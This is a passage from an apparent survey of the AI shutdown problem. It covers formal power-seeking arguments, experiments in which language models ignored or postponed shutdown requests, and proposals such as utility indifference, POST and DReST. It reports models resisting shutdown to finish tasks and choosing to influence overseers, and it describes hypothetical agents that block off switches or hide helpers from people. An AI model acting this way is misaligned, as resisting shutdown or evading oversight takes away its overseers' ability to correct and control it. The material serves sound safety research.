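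Turner and colleagues prove a more general version. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and one part contains a copy of everything the agent can do in the other, with only the names of the states changed. Then, for any initial distribution of rewards, at least as many ways of rearranging them favour the part with more options as favour the other. Once the robot is off, it can only remain off, so almost any part of the environment where it can settle down contains a copy of that one option.

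This counting depends on how the modeller represents shutdown. It shuffles the reward for being off along with the other rewards, but designers usually set that reward themselves. If they fix it at 0, the signs of the other rewards determine whether the robot avoids shutdown, as in the discussion of death and semimeasures. If the model has a dead end instead of an absorbing state, there is no reward to shuffle, and someone must separately specify the value of a finished history. If the states describe the whole building and not just the robot, shutdown leads to a long series of different states, and the rest of the environment may not contain a copy of that series.

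Thorstad's "Dreamland" objection changes only the number of states. It replaces the off state with a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. These states represent harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. With 91 such states and nine rooms, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 91% of the possible reward arrangements, so most reward functions favour going there. If we accept this result, designers have an easy way to get agents to retire. If we reject it because an agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally, we are no longer counting arrangements, and the original argument, which depends on that counting, also loses its support.

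Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose somebody could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Under most rearrangements of an ordinary person's values for these four outcomes, one of the crimes would have the highest value, but that is little evidence of what the person will do. The number of such rearrangements would matter only if training could easily have produced the rearranged rewards.

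Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) assume that training makes an agent behave optimally in the states it visits, and that all reward functions that fit this behaviour are equally likely. Suppose one of these functions makes shutting down optimal in a new situation. If its reward for being off is swapped with its reward for a state to which the agent can always return, shutting down is no longer optimal for a sufficiently patient agent. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has an equally likely counterpart that doesn't, and more states of this kind provide more counterparts. Thorstad replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that current systems apply what they have learned to new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one. This seems a sound objection to the assumption of equal likelihood, but it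 leaves open how well an agent trained on tasks without interruptions will respond to its first one.

### Language models told to stop

Thorstad writes that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

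Explicitly telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced their rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the prompt added that this applied even if it interfered with the current task, and to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Thorstad also cites a 2025 study by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, in which clearer instructions eliminated resistance in three leading models, even when the models learned that a more capable system would replace them.

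The original task did not mention interruption. It required the models to solve the problems, much as F delivered requires the robot to deliver, and an agent that stops early fails such an objective. The high rates of resistance are therefore better evidence that these models acted as if they still had to finish the task than that they valued their own survival. Thorstad adds that the study covered one harmless task and that the problem lay mostly with Grok 4, but the second point holds only for the runs with explicit instructions. Without those instructions, all three models resisted shutdown most of the time.

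*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) tested seven newer models. They inserted a shutdown request into recorded sessions of AI agents doing programming work and recorded the model's next response. In the main runs, the instructions named a trusted operator, listed stopping as one possible response, and let the model check whether the request carried the operator's signature. Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the source of the tasks.

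In a smaller set of runs, the request arrived as plain text with no way to verify it. The researchers also hid fake requests in files that the models read while working, and stopping in response to these was a mistake. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

| Model | Did not comply, verifiable request | Did not comply, plain request | Stopped for a fake request |
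|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Most models complied more often in the main runs, which gave them rules about interruption that the plain runs lacked. The runs also differed in other ways, so the signature check alone may not explain the improvement. A low rate in the second column isn't always good, since Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a real request but also stopped for most of the fake ones. A clause such as G(request → F off) therefore needs a definition of *request* that includes who sent it.

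Some models kept working even after confirming that a shutdown request was genuine. Kimi K3 postponed one shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Depending on the source of the tasks, 12% to 26% of the non-compliant responses prioritized the task, and another 5% to 14% described it as nearly finished. These figures cover only stated reasons, and about half of the non-compliant responses on one benchmark gave none.

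In the main runs, models complied with the request most reliably when told that the team had cancelled the task. We would expect this if their main objective were to finish the task, because a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish. This behavior also resembles Cohen and Levesque's escape condition, under which an agent may drop a goal once the reason for it no longer holds.

The model already had the shutdown request when each trial began, so the trials tested only the first of Thornley's conditions. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would have scored as fully compliant.

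## Objectives meant to be neutral about when the agent stops

An agent that meets the six premises of Thornley's theorem and has a preference about its shutdown button will act on that preference. Several proposals are meant to produce agents that either lack such a preference or have a harmless one.

### Cancelling the stakes

Stuart Armstrong proposed *utility indifference* in 2010, and Nate Soares and colleagues analysed it in 2015. The designer writes one utility function, $U_N$, for histories in which nobody presses the button, and another, $U_S$, for histories in which somebody does. A history with a press is then worth

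$$U_S + \text{E}(U_N \mid \text{no press}) - \text{E}(U_S \mid \text{press})$$

where the agent works out both expected values for the action it is considering. It therefore expects the same utility with or without a press.

Suppose a robot has delivered 10 parcels and will deliver 50 more if it stays on. A fixed shutdown bonus of 50 makes it indifferent to being shut down, but only until a second lift opens and raises the number of parcels it could still deliver to 55. The correction rises automatically from 50 to 55, so the robot stays indifferent.

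The chance of a press now has no effect on the robot's choices, so it acts as if nobody will ever press the button. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) repeat Soares and colleagues' objection that such an agent has no incentive to keep its button working. Suppose the wire to the button has come loose, and fixing it takes as long as one delivery. The repair would lower the robot's value from 60 to 59, so the robot leaves the wire loose. If it could deliver one more parcel by using the wire to tie a door open, it would pull the wire out. For the same reason, it wouldn't spend time fitting an off switch to a helper robot.

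Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, adds that these agents make long-term investments even when they will almost certainly be shut down before the investments pay off. He points out that Armstrong specifies a utility function but no method for training an agent to have it. Training the agent to believe that shutdown is impossible would have similar effects on its choices, but the agent might discover the truth or distort its other beliefs to fit the false one.

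### Shutdown as the goal, and deadlines

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson (2025) propose giving the agent the goal of shutting itself down and having it do useful work to reach that goal. For example, the robot might receive its shutdown code after delivering the last parcel. If it escaped control, it would presumably switch itself off, which would be a fairly harmless failure.

The main objection is that useful work may not be the quickest way to get shut down. If the round takes ten steps, but tipping a tray over the operator's desk makes the operator switch the robot off in two, the robot tips the tray. Thornley and colleagues also worry that such an agent might do serious harm to ensure that nobody can turn it back on. That risk depends on how the designer writes the goal. One moment of being off satisfies F off, but FG off requires the robot to stay off permanently, which gives it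 a reason to prevent anyone from restarting it.

David Dalrymple (2022) suggests instead a utility function that covers only a limited time. A robot that counts only today's parcels gains nothing from still running tomorrow. But it can still gain from resisting shutdown today. Thornley and colleagues also doubt that any time limit is both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe.

### Leaving the decision to a human

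In the *off-switch game* of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), the robot has the same objective as the human but isn't sure what it is. The robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Let $u$ be the plan's value to the human, with shutdown worth 0. Acting immediately is worth E($u$) to the robot. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth E(max($u$, 0)), which is never less than E($u$) or 0.

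Suppose the robot thinks a route through the lobby is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting immediately is worth 7 − 6 = 1. Waiting for the operator is worth 7, because the operator will stop the robot in the bad case. If the operator makes the wrong decision with probability $q$, waiting is worth $7 - 13q$, so the robot still waits if $q$ is below about 0.46.

As the robot becomes more certain, it tolerates fewer mistakes from the operator. If it is 99% sure that the route is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth $9.9 - 10.1q$, so it overrides any operator who errs more than about 2% of the time. Private information can also make the robot defer less, as in the partially observable version of the game.

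Thornley and colleagues object that the robot must already have the goal of maximising the human's utility, which seems to require solving the problem of aligning it with human preferences. If training produces a robot that cares only about parcels, the human's decision gives it no information relevant to its goal.

Laurent Orseau and Armstrong (2016) change the training method instead, so that interruptions don't teach the agent to avoid them. Thornley and colleagues report that in a 2017 test by Jan Leike and colleagues, a learner of the type their theory covers allowed shutdown, while A2C, which is of another type, came to resist it. Even when the method works, it only ensures that training never rewards avoiding shutdown, so the agent could still resist in a new situation.

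### Preferences only between histories of equal length

Thornley's own proposal gives up the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete. He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers $X$ to $Y$ if it would always choose $X$ over $Y$, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. The length of a history is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent satisfies *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST) if

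1. it has a preference between many pairs of histories of the same length;
2. it lacks a preference between every pair of histories of different lengths.

The notation ⟨1, 2⟩ means that the robot delivers one parcel in step 1 and two in step 2, and is then shut down. A robot that satisfies POST can prefer ⟨1, 2⟩ to ⟨0, 2⟩. But it chooses at random between ⟨1⟩ and ⟨1, 2⟩, and also between ⟨1⟩ and ⟨1, 1000⟩. No single utility function can represent this, because ⟨1⟩ would need the same utility as both ⟨1, 2⟩ and ⟨1, 1000⟩, which have different utilities.

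Incomplete preferences can lead an agent into bad trades. The robot might swap ⟨1, 2⟩ for ⟨1⟩, and then ⟨1⟩ for ⟨0, 2⟩, which is worse than what it started with. One worry is that a capable agent would notice this and complete its preferences. Thornley replies that it can make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing ⟨0, 2⟩ once it has given up ⟨1, 2⟩. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let the past affect choices in this way, but a designer only needs such behavior to be possible.

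Another worry is that the robot will choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown. Thornley answers that actual agents choose between lotteries, and that a competent agent's options all give some probability to the same lengths. Resisting might make shutdown after step 1 unlikely, but not impossible. An agent that gave a length zero probability could never revise this by updating on evidence, and would bet against that length on any terms.

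The argument therefore needs conditions on lotteries. The first is *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries* (POSL), which says that the agent has preferences only between lotteries that give positive probability to exactly the same lengths. Thornley derives it from POST and three conditions that he expects competent agents to meet. The second is *If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts* (ILPACS). For example, if an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose your free flavour, and you have no preference between the flavours on it, you wouldn't pay the owner a dollar to bias the wheel.

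POSL and ILPACS together imply *Neutrality*. Suppose lotteries $X$ and $Y$ cover the same lengths, and the agent likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$ given each length and prefers it given at least one. Neutrality means that the agent then always chooses $X$. The proof splits each lottery into parts by length. By POSL, the agent has no preference between the parts of $X$. Moving from $X$ to $Y$ makes at least one part worse and none better, and may also change the parts' probabilities. This is a costly shift, so by ILPACS the agent prefers $X$.

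### A robot that won't pay for a later shutdown

Thornley illustrates Neutrality with an agent that makes paperclips. The same numbers can describe a robot that delivers parcels and whose operator wants to shut it down after step 1. If the robot allows this, it delivers one parcel in step 1. If it resists, it spends step 1 blocking the switch and delivers nothing, but it will probably still be on in step 2, when it can deliver two parcels.

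| | Parcels if shut down after step 1 | Parcels if shut down after step 2 | Expected parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

A robot that maximises expected parcels resists shutdown. A neutral robot compares the two rows separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives one more parcel at either length, so the neutral robot always allows it.

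Thornley extends this to larger sets of options by adding *Maximality*, under which the agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, and chooses at random among the rest. A neutral agent then never resists shutdown if every way of resisting has an alternative that allows shutdown, is at least as good given each length, and is better given at least one. Thornley expects such an alternative to exist in almost all situations, because resisting takes time and energy that the agent could spend on its goals.

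The robot will reliably leave the switch alone only if blocking it means delivering fewer parcels, though the difference can be tiny. If both options gave the same number of parcels for each length, the robot would choose between them at random. Designers can help by ensuring that resistance reduces deliveries, and Thornley suggests that training the robot to have even a weak and patchy aversion to resisting would also help.

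### From Neutrality to Neutrality+

Neutrality alone doesn't settle ordinary decisions. Suppose the robot can deliver one parcel in step 1, or repair its trolley in step 1 and deliver three parcels in step 2. Delivering is better if shutdown comes after step 1, and repairing is better if it comes after step 2, so Neutrality doesn't apply.

Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*. For each length $i$, he assumes that the agent's preferences between lotteries of that length obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which gives a utility function $u_i$. Write $X_i$ for the part of $X$ with length $i$. If $X$ and $Y$ cover the same finite set of lengths, and

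$$\sum_i u_i(X_i) > \sum_i u_i(Y_i)$$

then the agent always chooses $X$. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear in the sum. Within each length the agent still maximises expected utility in the usual way.

The sum only makes sense if the different $u_i$ share a scale. Thornley fixes the scale with a condition he calls the *Ramsey Yardstick*. The condition involves two lotteries that each give the same two lengths probability 1/2. One lottery includes a gain at the first length, and the other includes a gain at the second. The two gains count the same if the agent is indifferent between the lotteries. Designers can choose the scale by training the agent to be indifferent between particular lotteries.

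The proof also assumes that preferences are transitive. An invented example with two lengths shows how it works.

| Lottery | Utility if short | Utility if long | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| $A$ | 3.5 | 5 | 8.5 |
| $A^*$ | 2.5 | 6 | 8.5 |
| $Y$ | 2 | 6 | 8 |

$X$ and $Y$ can give the two lengths any positive probabilities, while $A$ and $A^*$ give each length probability 1/2. By Neutrality, the agent prefers $X$ to $A$, because $X$ is better if the history is short and equally good if it is long. By the Yardstick, it is indifferent between $A$ and $A^*$, which differ only by a shift of one unit of utility from the short length to the long one. It prefers $A^*$ to $Y$, again by Neutrality, so by transitivity it prefers $X$ to $Y$. With more lengths, the proof shifts utility between two lengths at a time, and a weak independence condition ensures that the other lengths don't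 affect the comparison.

With equal scales, repairing the trolley totals 0 + 3 = 3 and delivering totals 1 + 1 = 2, so the robot repairs the trolley, even if shutdown after step 1 has probability 0.99. A designer who expects early shutdowns can give short histories more weight, so the robot needn't act as if all lengths were equally likely. But the weights don't change when the robot learns that today's risk is unusually high.

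With infinitely many possible lengths, the designer has to choose scales that keep the sum finite, for example by using the weights that a constant 0.01 hazard would give. If the rewards at each step don't depend on when shutdown comes, the sum is the discounted return with γ = 0.99 and no shutdown in the model. As we saw with discounting, a robot with this objective would give up no reward to lock its off switch.

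### Training with DReST

Training usually favours agents that always pick the same best action, whereas POST requires some random choices. Thornley and colleagues therefore use *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories* (DReST). The agent goes through the same environment many times in a row, without remembering which lengths it chose before. In run number $i$, an item of value $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,a - (i-1)/k} \times \frac{c}{m}$$

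where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, $a$ is the number of earlier runs with the length the agent has now chosen, $k$ is the number of available lengths, and $m$ is the highest total value it could collect with that length. Repeating a length lowers the reward, and dividing by $m$ stops the agent from favouring a length just because it offers more.

Suppose an agent does two runs, each of which can have either of two lengths, with λ = 0.9, and always collects everything available. It earns 1 on the first run, then about 0.95 on the second if it repeats the length or 1.05 if it switches. An agent with a memory would always switch, but one without a memory can only choose a fixed probability for each length, and it is most likely to switch when each probability is 1/2. Thornley and colleagues prove that for any number of runs above one, every optimal policy chooses all lengths equally often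 and collects as much as possible for each.

The experiments measure these two features separately. *Neutrality* here is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, $-\sum_l p_l \log_2 p_l$, which is 1 when the agent chooses between two lengths with equal probability and 0 when it always chooses the same length. *Usefulness* is the fraction of the available value that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

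In the first experiments, simple learning agents moved around a small grid with three coins and a button that delayed shutdown from step 4 to step 8. After 131,072 runs, agents trained with DReST scored 0.99 on neutrality, compared with 0.20 for agents trained with ordinary rewards. On usefulness, they scored 0.90, compared with 0.94. Both groups learned to collect coins about equally quickly.

In a real task, $m$ may be unknown, so Thornley and colleagues left it out of the formula and varied the value of one of two coins. The neutrality score stayed above 0.5 even when that coin was worth ten times as much as the other, or a tenth as much. But with two lengths, a score of 0.5 means that the agent chooses one of them about 89% of the time. They argue that this much neutrality is enough, since someone who willingly flips a biased coin has no reason to pay to bias it further.

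In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the behaviour carries over to new environments. They trained neural networks on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids based on other designs. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 multiple-choice descriptions of grids and tested it on 1,000 new ones with higher coin values.

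| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary rewards | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary rewards | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Surprisingly, the DReST agents were more useful than the ordinary agents on new grids, although the ordinary agents did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices kept the DReST agents from overfitting.

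These scores only measure choices between known lengths. A neutral agent should also not give up reward to change the probability of each length. Cullen and colleagues gave the language model 100 prompts with two options. One had a higher expected reward but reduced human oversight by influencing the overseer, and the other kept oversight and gave more reward for each length. The model trained with ordinary rewards chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%, whereas a neutral agent would never do so. We would expect roughly the same rate as the DReST model's from a model that had merely learned to pick at random.

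A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* uses two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and lets them pay to influence when shutdown occurs. Qwen's average probability of paying was 0.62 before DReST training and 0.30 after it, while Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on 1% or fewer afterward. This is better evidence of a lasting change, but the models still paid fairly often.

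Thornley hopes that POST will be easier to instil than human values because it is simple and people can easily observe a history's length. The experiments haven't compared the two. An agent would also have to generalize from choices between a few known lengths to real situations, where there are many ways to resist shutdown.

### Plans that get in the way of shutdown

A neutral agent can still block its off switch by accident. In Thornley's example, an agent built to make paperclips puts its factory on the most convenient site, which happens to be on top of the shutdown button. No alternative would give it more paperclips, however long it runs, so Neutrality doesn't rule this out. Thornley recommends building in several separate ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

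Cases where survival is evidence of something else are more troublesome. In a modified version of the two-length example, the robot delivers ten parcels in step 2 if it resists and is still on, because successful resistance would show that it is more powerful than it thought. Allowing shutdown still gives 1 or 3 parcels, but resisting now gives 0 or 10. Thornley notes that Neutrality no longer applies. Neutrality+ does apply and, with equal scales, favours resisting by 10 to 4.

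He replies that surviving after a *weak* attempt to resist would be even better evidence of power. If that evidence raises the figure from 10 to 11, the robot prefers the weak attempt, which in his example raises its chance of surviving step 1 by only 0.0001. He also expects that staying on after allowing shutdown would be good news, because it would suggest that people are willing to let the agent pursue its goals. This seems plausible for many agents, but POST doesn't guarantee that they will believe it.

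Neutral agents may also *manage the news*, which means arranging in advance to resist shutdown after good news or seek it after bad news. Suppose the robot will have delivered two parcels by the end of step 2, when it learns the result of a coin toss. After heads, it will stay on for step 3 but deliver nothing more. After tails, it will probably be shut down before step 3, but would deliver three more parcels if it stayed on. It could build a helper that resists shutdown only after tails. (Thornley's text says heads here, but his numbers require tails.)

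The helper raises the probability of tails followed by survival from 0.1 to 0.4. Long histories then contain 3.33 parcels on average instead of 2.5, and short ones still contain two, so a neutral robot builds the helper if doing so loses no parcels. With equal scales, Neutrality+ rules out building it only if that reduces the number of parcels by more than about 0.42 at every length. Once the robot has seen the coin, resisting no longer changes the probability of heads or tails given each length, and the robot allows shutdown again. The problem therefore arises only for agents that can bind themselves or others in advance.

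Neutrality+ also gives unlikely lengths as much influence as likely ones. Suppose the robot is considering an action so outrageous that people would shut it down at once with probability 0.9999. Its choice still depends on how many parcels it expects if they don't. Training will almost never include that case, so nobody can easily check what the robot expects there.

### When the world outlasts the agent

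For POST, a designer can define shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal and count "the signal never comes" as one of the trajectory lengths. Losing power or being hit by a car is then an event within a trajectory and doesn't end it. In Thornley's example, a robot that will receive the signal at step 5 can cross a busy road now or wait one step. Crossing gives utility 4 or 0 with equal probability, for an expected utility of 2, and waiting gives 3. The robot therefore waits, even though it is neutral about when the signal comes.

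The definition also limits the protection. If an operator stops the robot by pulling out its battery without sending the signal, the history's length doesn't change, but the robot delivers fewer parcels. A neutral robot would use resources to prevent that. The designer therefore has to define the shutdown signal to include every method people might use to stop the robot, but not ordinary accidents.

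The agent's preferences between histories of equal length may concern the world's history as well as its own. If the robot cares about all the parcels delivered in the building, those delivered after its shutdown count too. Suppose it can build a helper that will deliver 20 parcels after the robot is off, unless people notice the helper and stop it. Hiding the helper reduces deliveries by one parcel but prevents people from noticing it. No matter when the robot is shut down, hiding the helper leads to 19 more parcels, so Neutrality implies that the robot hides it.

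Thornley answers a general version of this worry by pointing out that the easiest helper for an AI system to make is an exact copy of itself, which would also be neutral. A capable helper that wasn't neutral would probably need its own training process, which people could watch for. This answer covers how a copy treats its own off switch, but not how the original treats the copy's off switch, since switching off the copy doesn't change how long the original runs.

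### What neutrality costs

An agent that is neutral about when it is shut down ignores what it would lose by provoking shutdown. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can work or steal to raise its user's bank balance. Working adds $1 now, and stealing adds $2. If the agent stays on for another step, it adds another $100. It stays on with probability 0.99 if it works and 0.01 if it steals. The expected total is about $100 for working and $3 for stealing, but stealing yields $1 more whether shutdown comes now or a step later, so a neutral agent steals.

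Thornley replies that the agent at least lets people shut it down afterwards, so they can retrain it to care about not stealing. If this lowers the value of stealing from 2 to 0, the agent works. But it still gives no weight to the $100 that its user loses when it gets itself shut down, so other offences that bring a small gain may need the same correction.

Thorstad argues that this loss of performance can be arbitrarily large. In his example, an agent has two steps to collect coins and can press a button for three more. An ordinary learner presses it and collects everything. A DReST agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. It still gets the highest possible usefulness score, because usefulness is relative to the episode length it chose. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who doesn't pay taxes because they reason that they will be richer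 for not paying, whether or not they go to jail.

Thornley had already discussed a similar example, in which a driver refuses to pay a shady character $10 to protect a car. The refusal is a mistake because the driver would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than keep the $10 and have a smashed one. A POST agent has no such preference between histories of different lengths, so by its own standards it makes no mistake. This argument defends the agent's consistency, but Thorstad objects that the agent's users do prefer some longer histories. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness omits those preferences.

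How much the users lose depends on who controls how long the robot runs. An operator who wants the robot to work late can leave it on, and it will keep delivering. Users lose out when the robot itself must act to stay in service, such as by renewing a permit whose expiry triggers the shutdown signal. If the renewal takes time from deliveries, a neutral robot lets the permit expire, even when everyone in the building wants the robot to continue.
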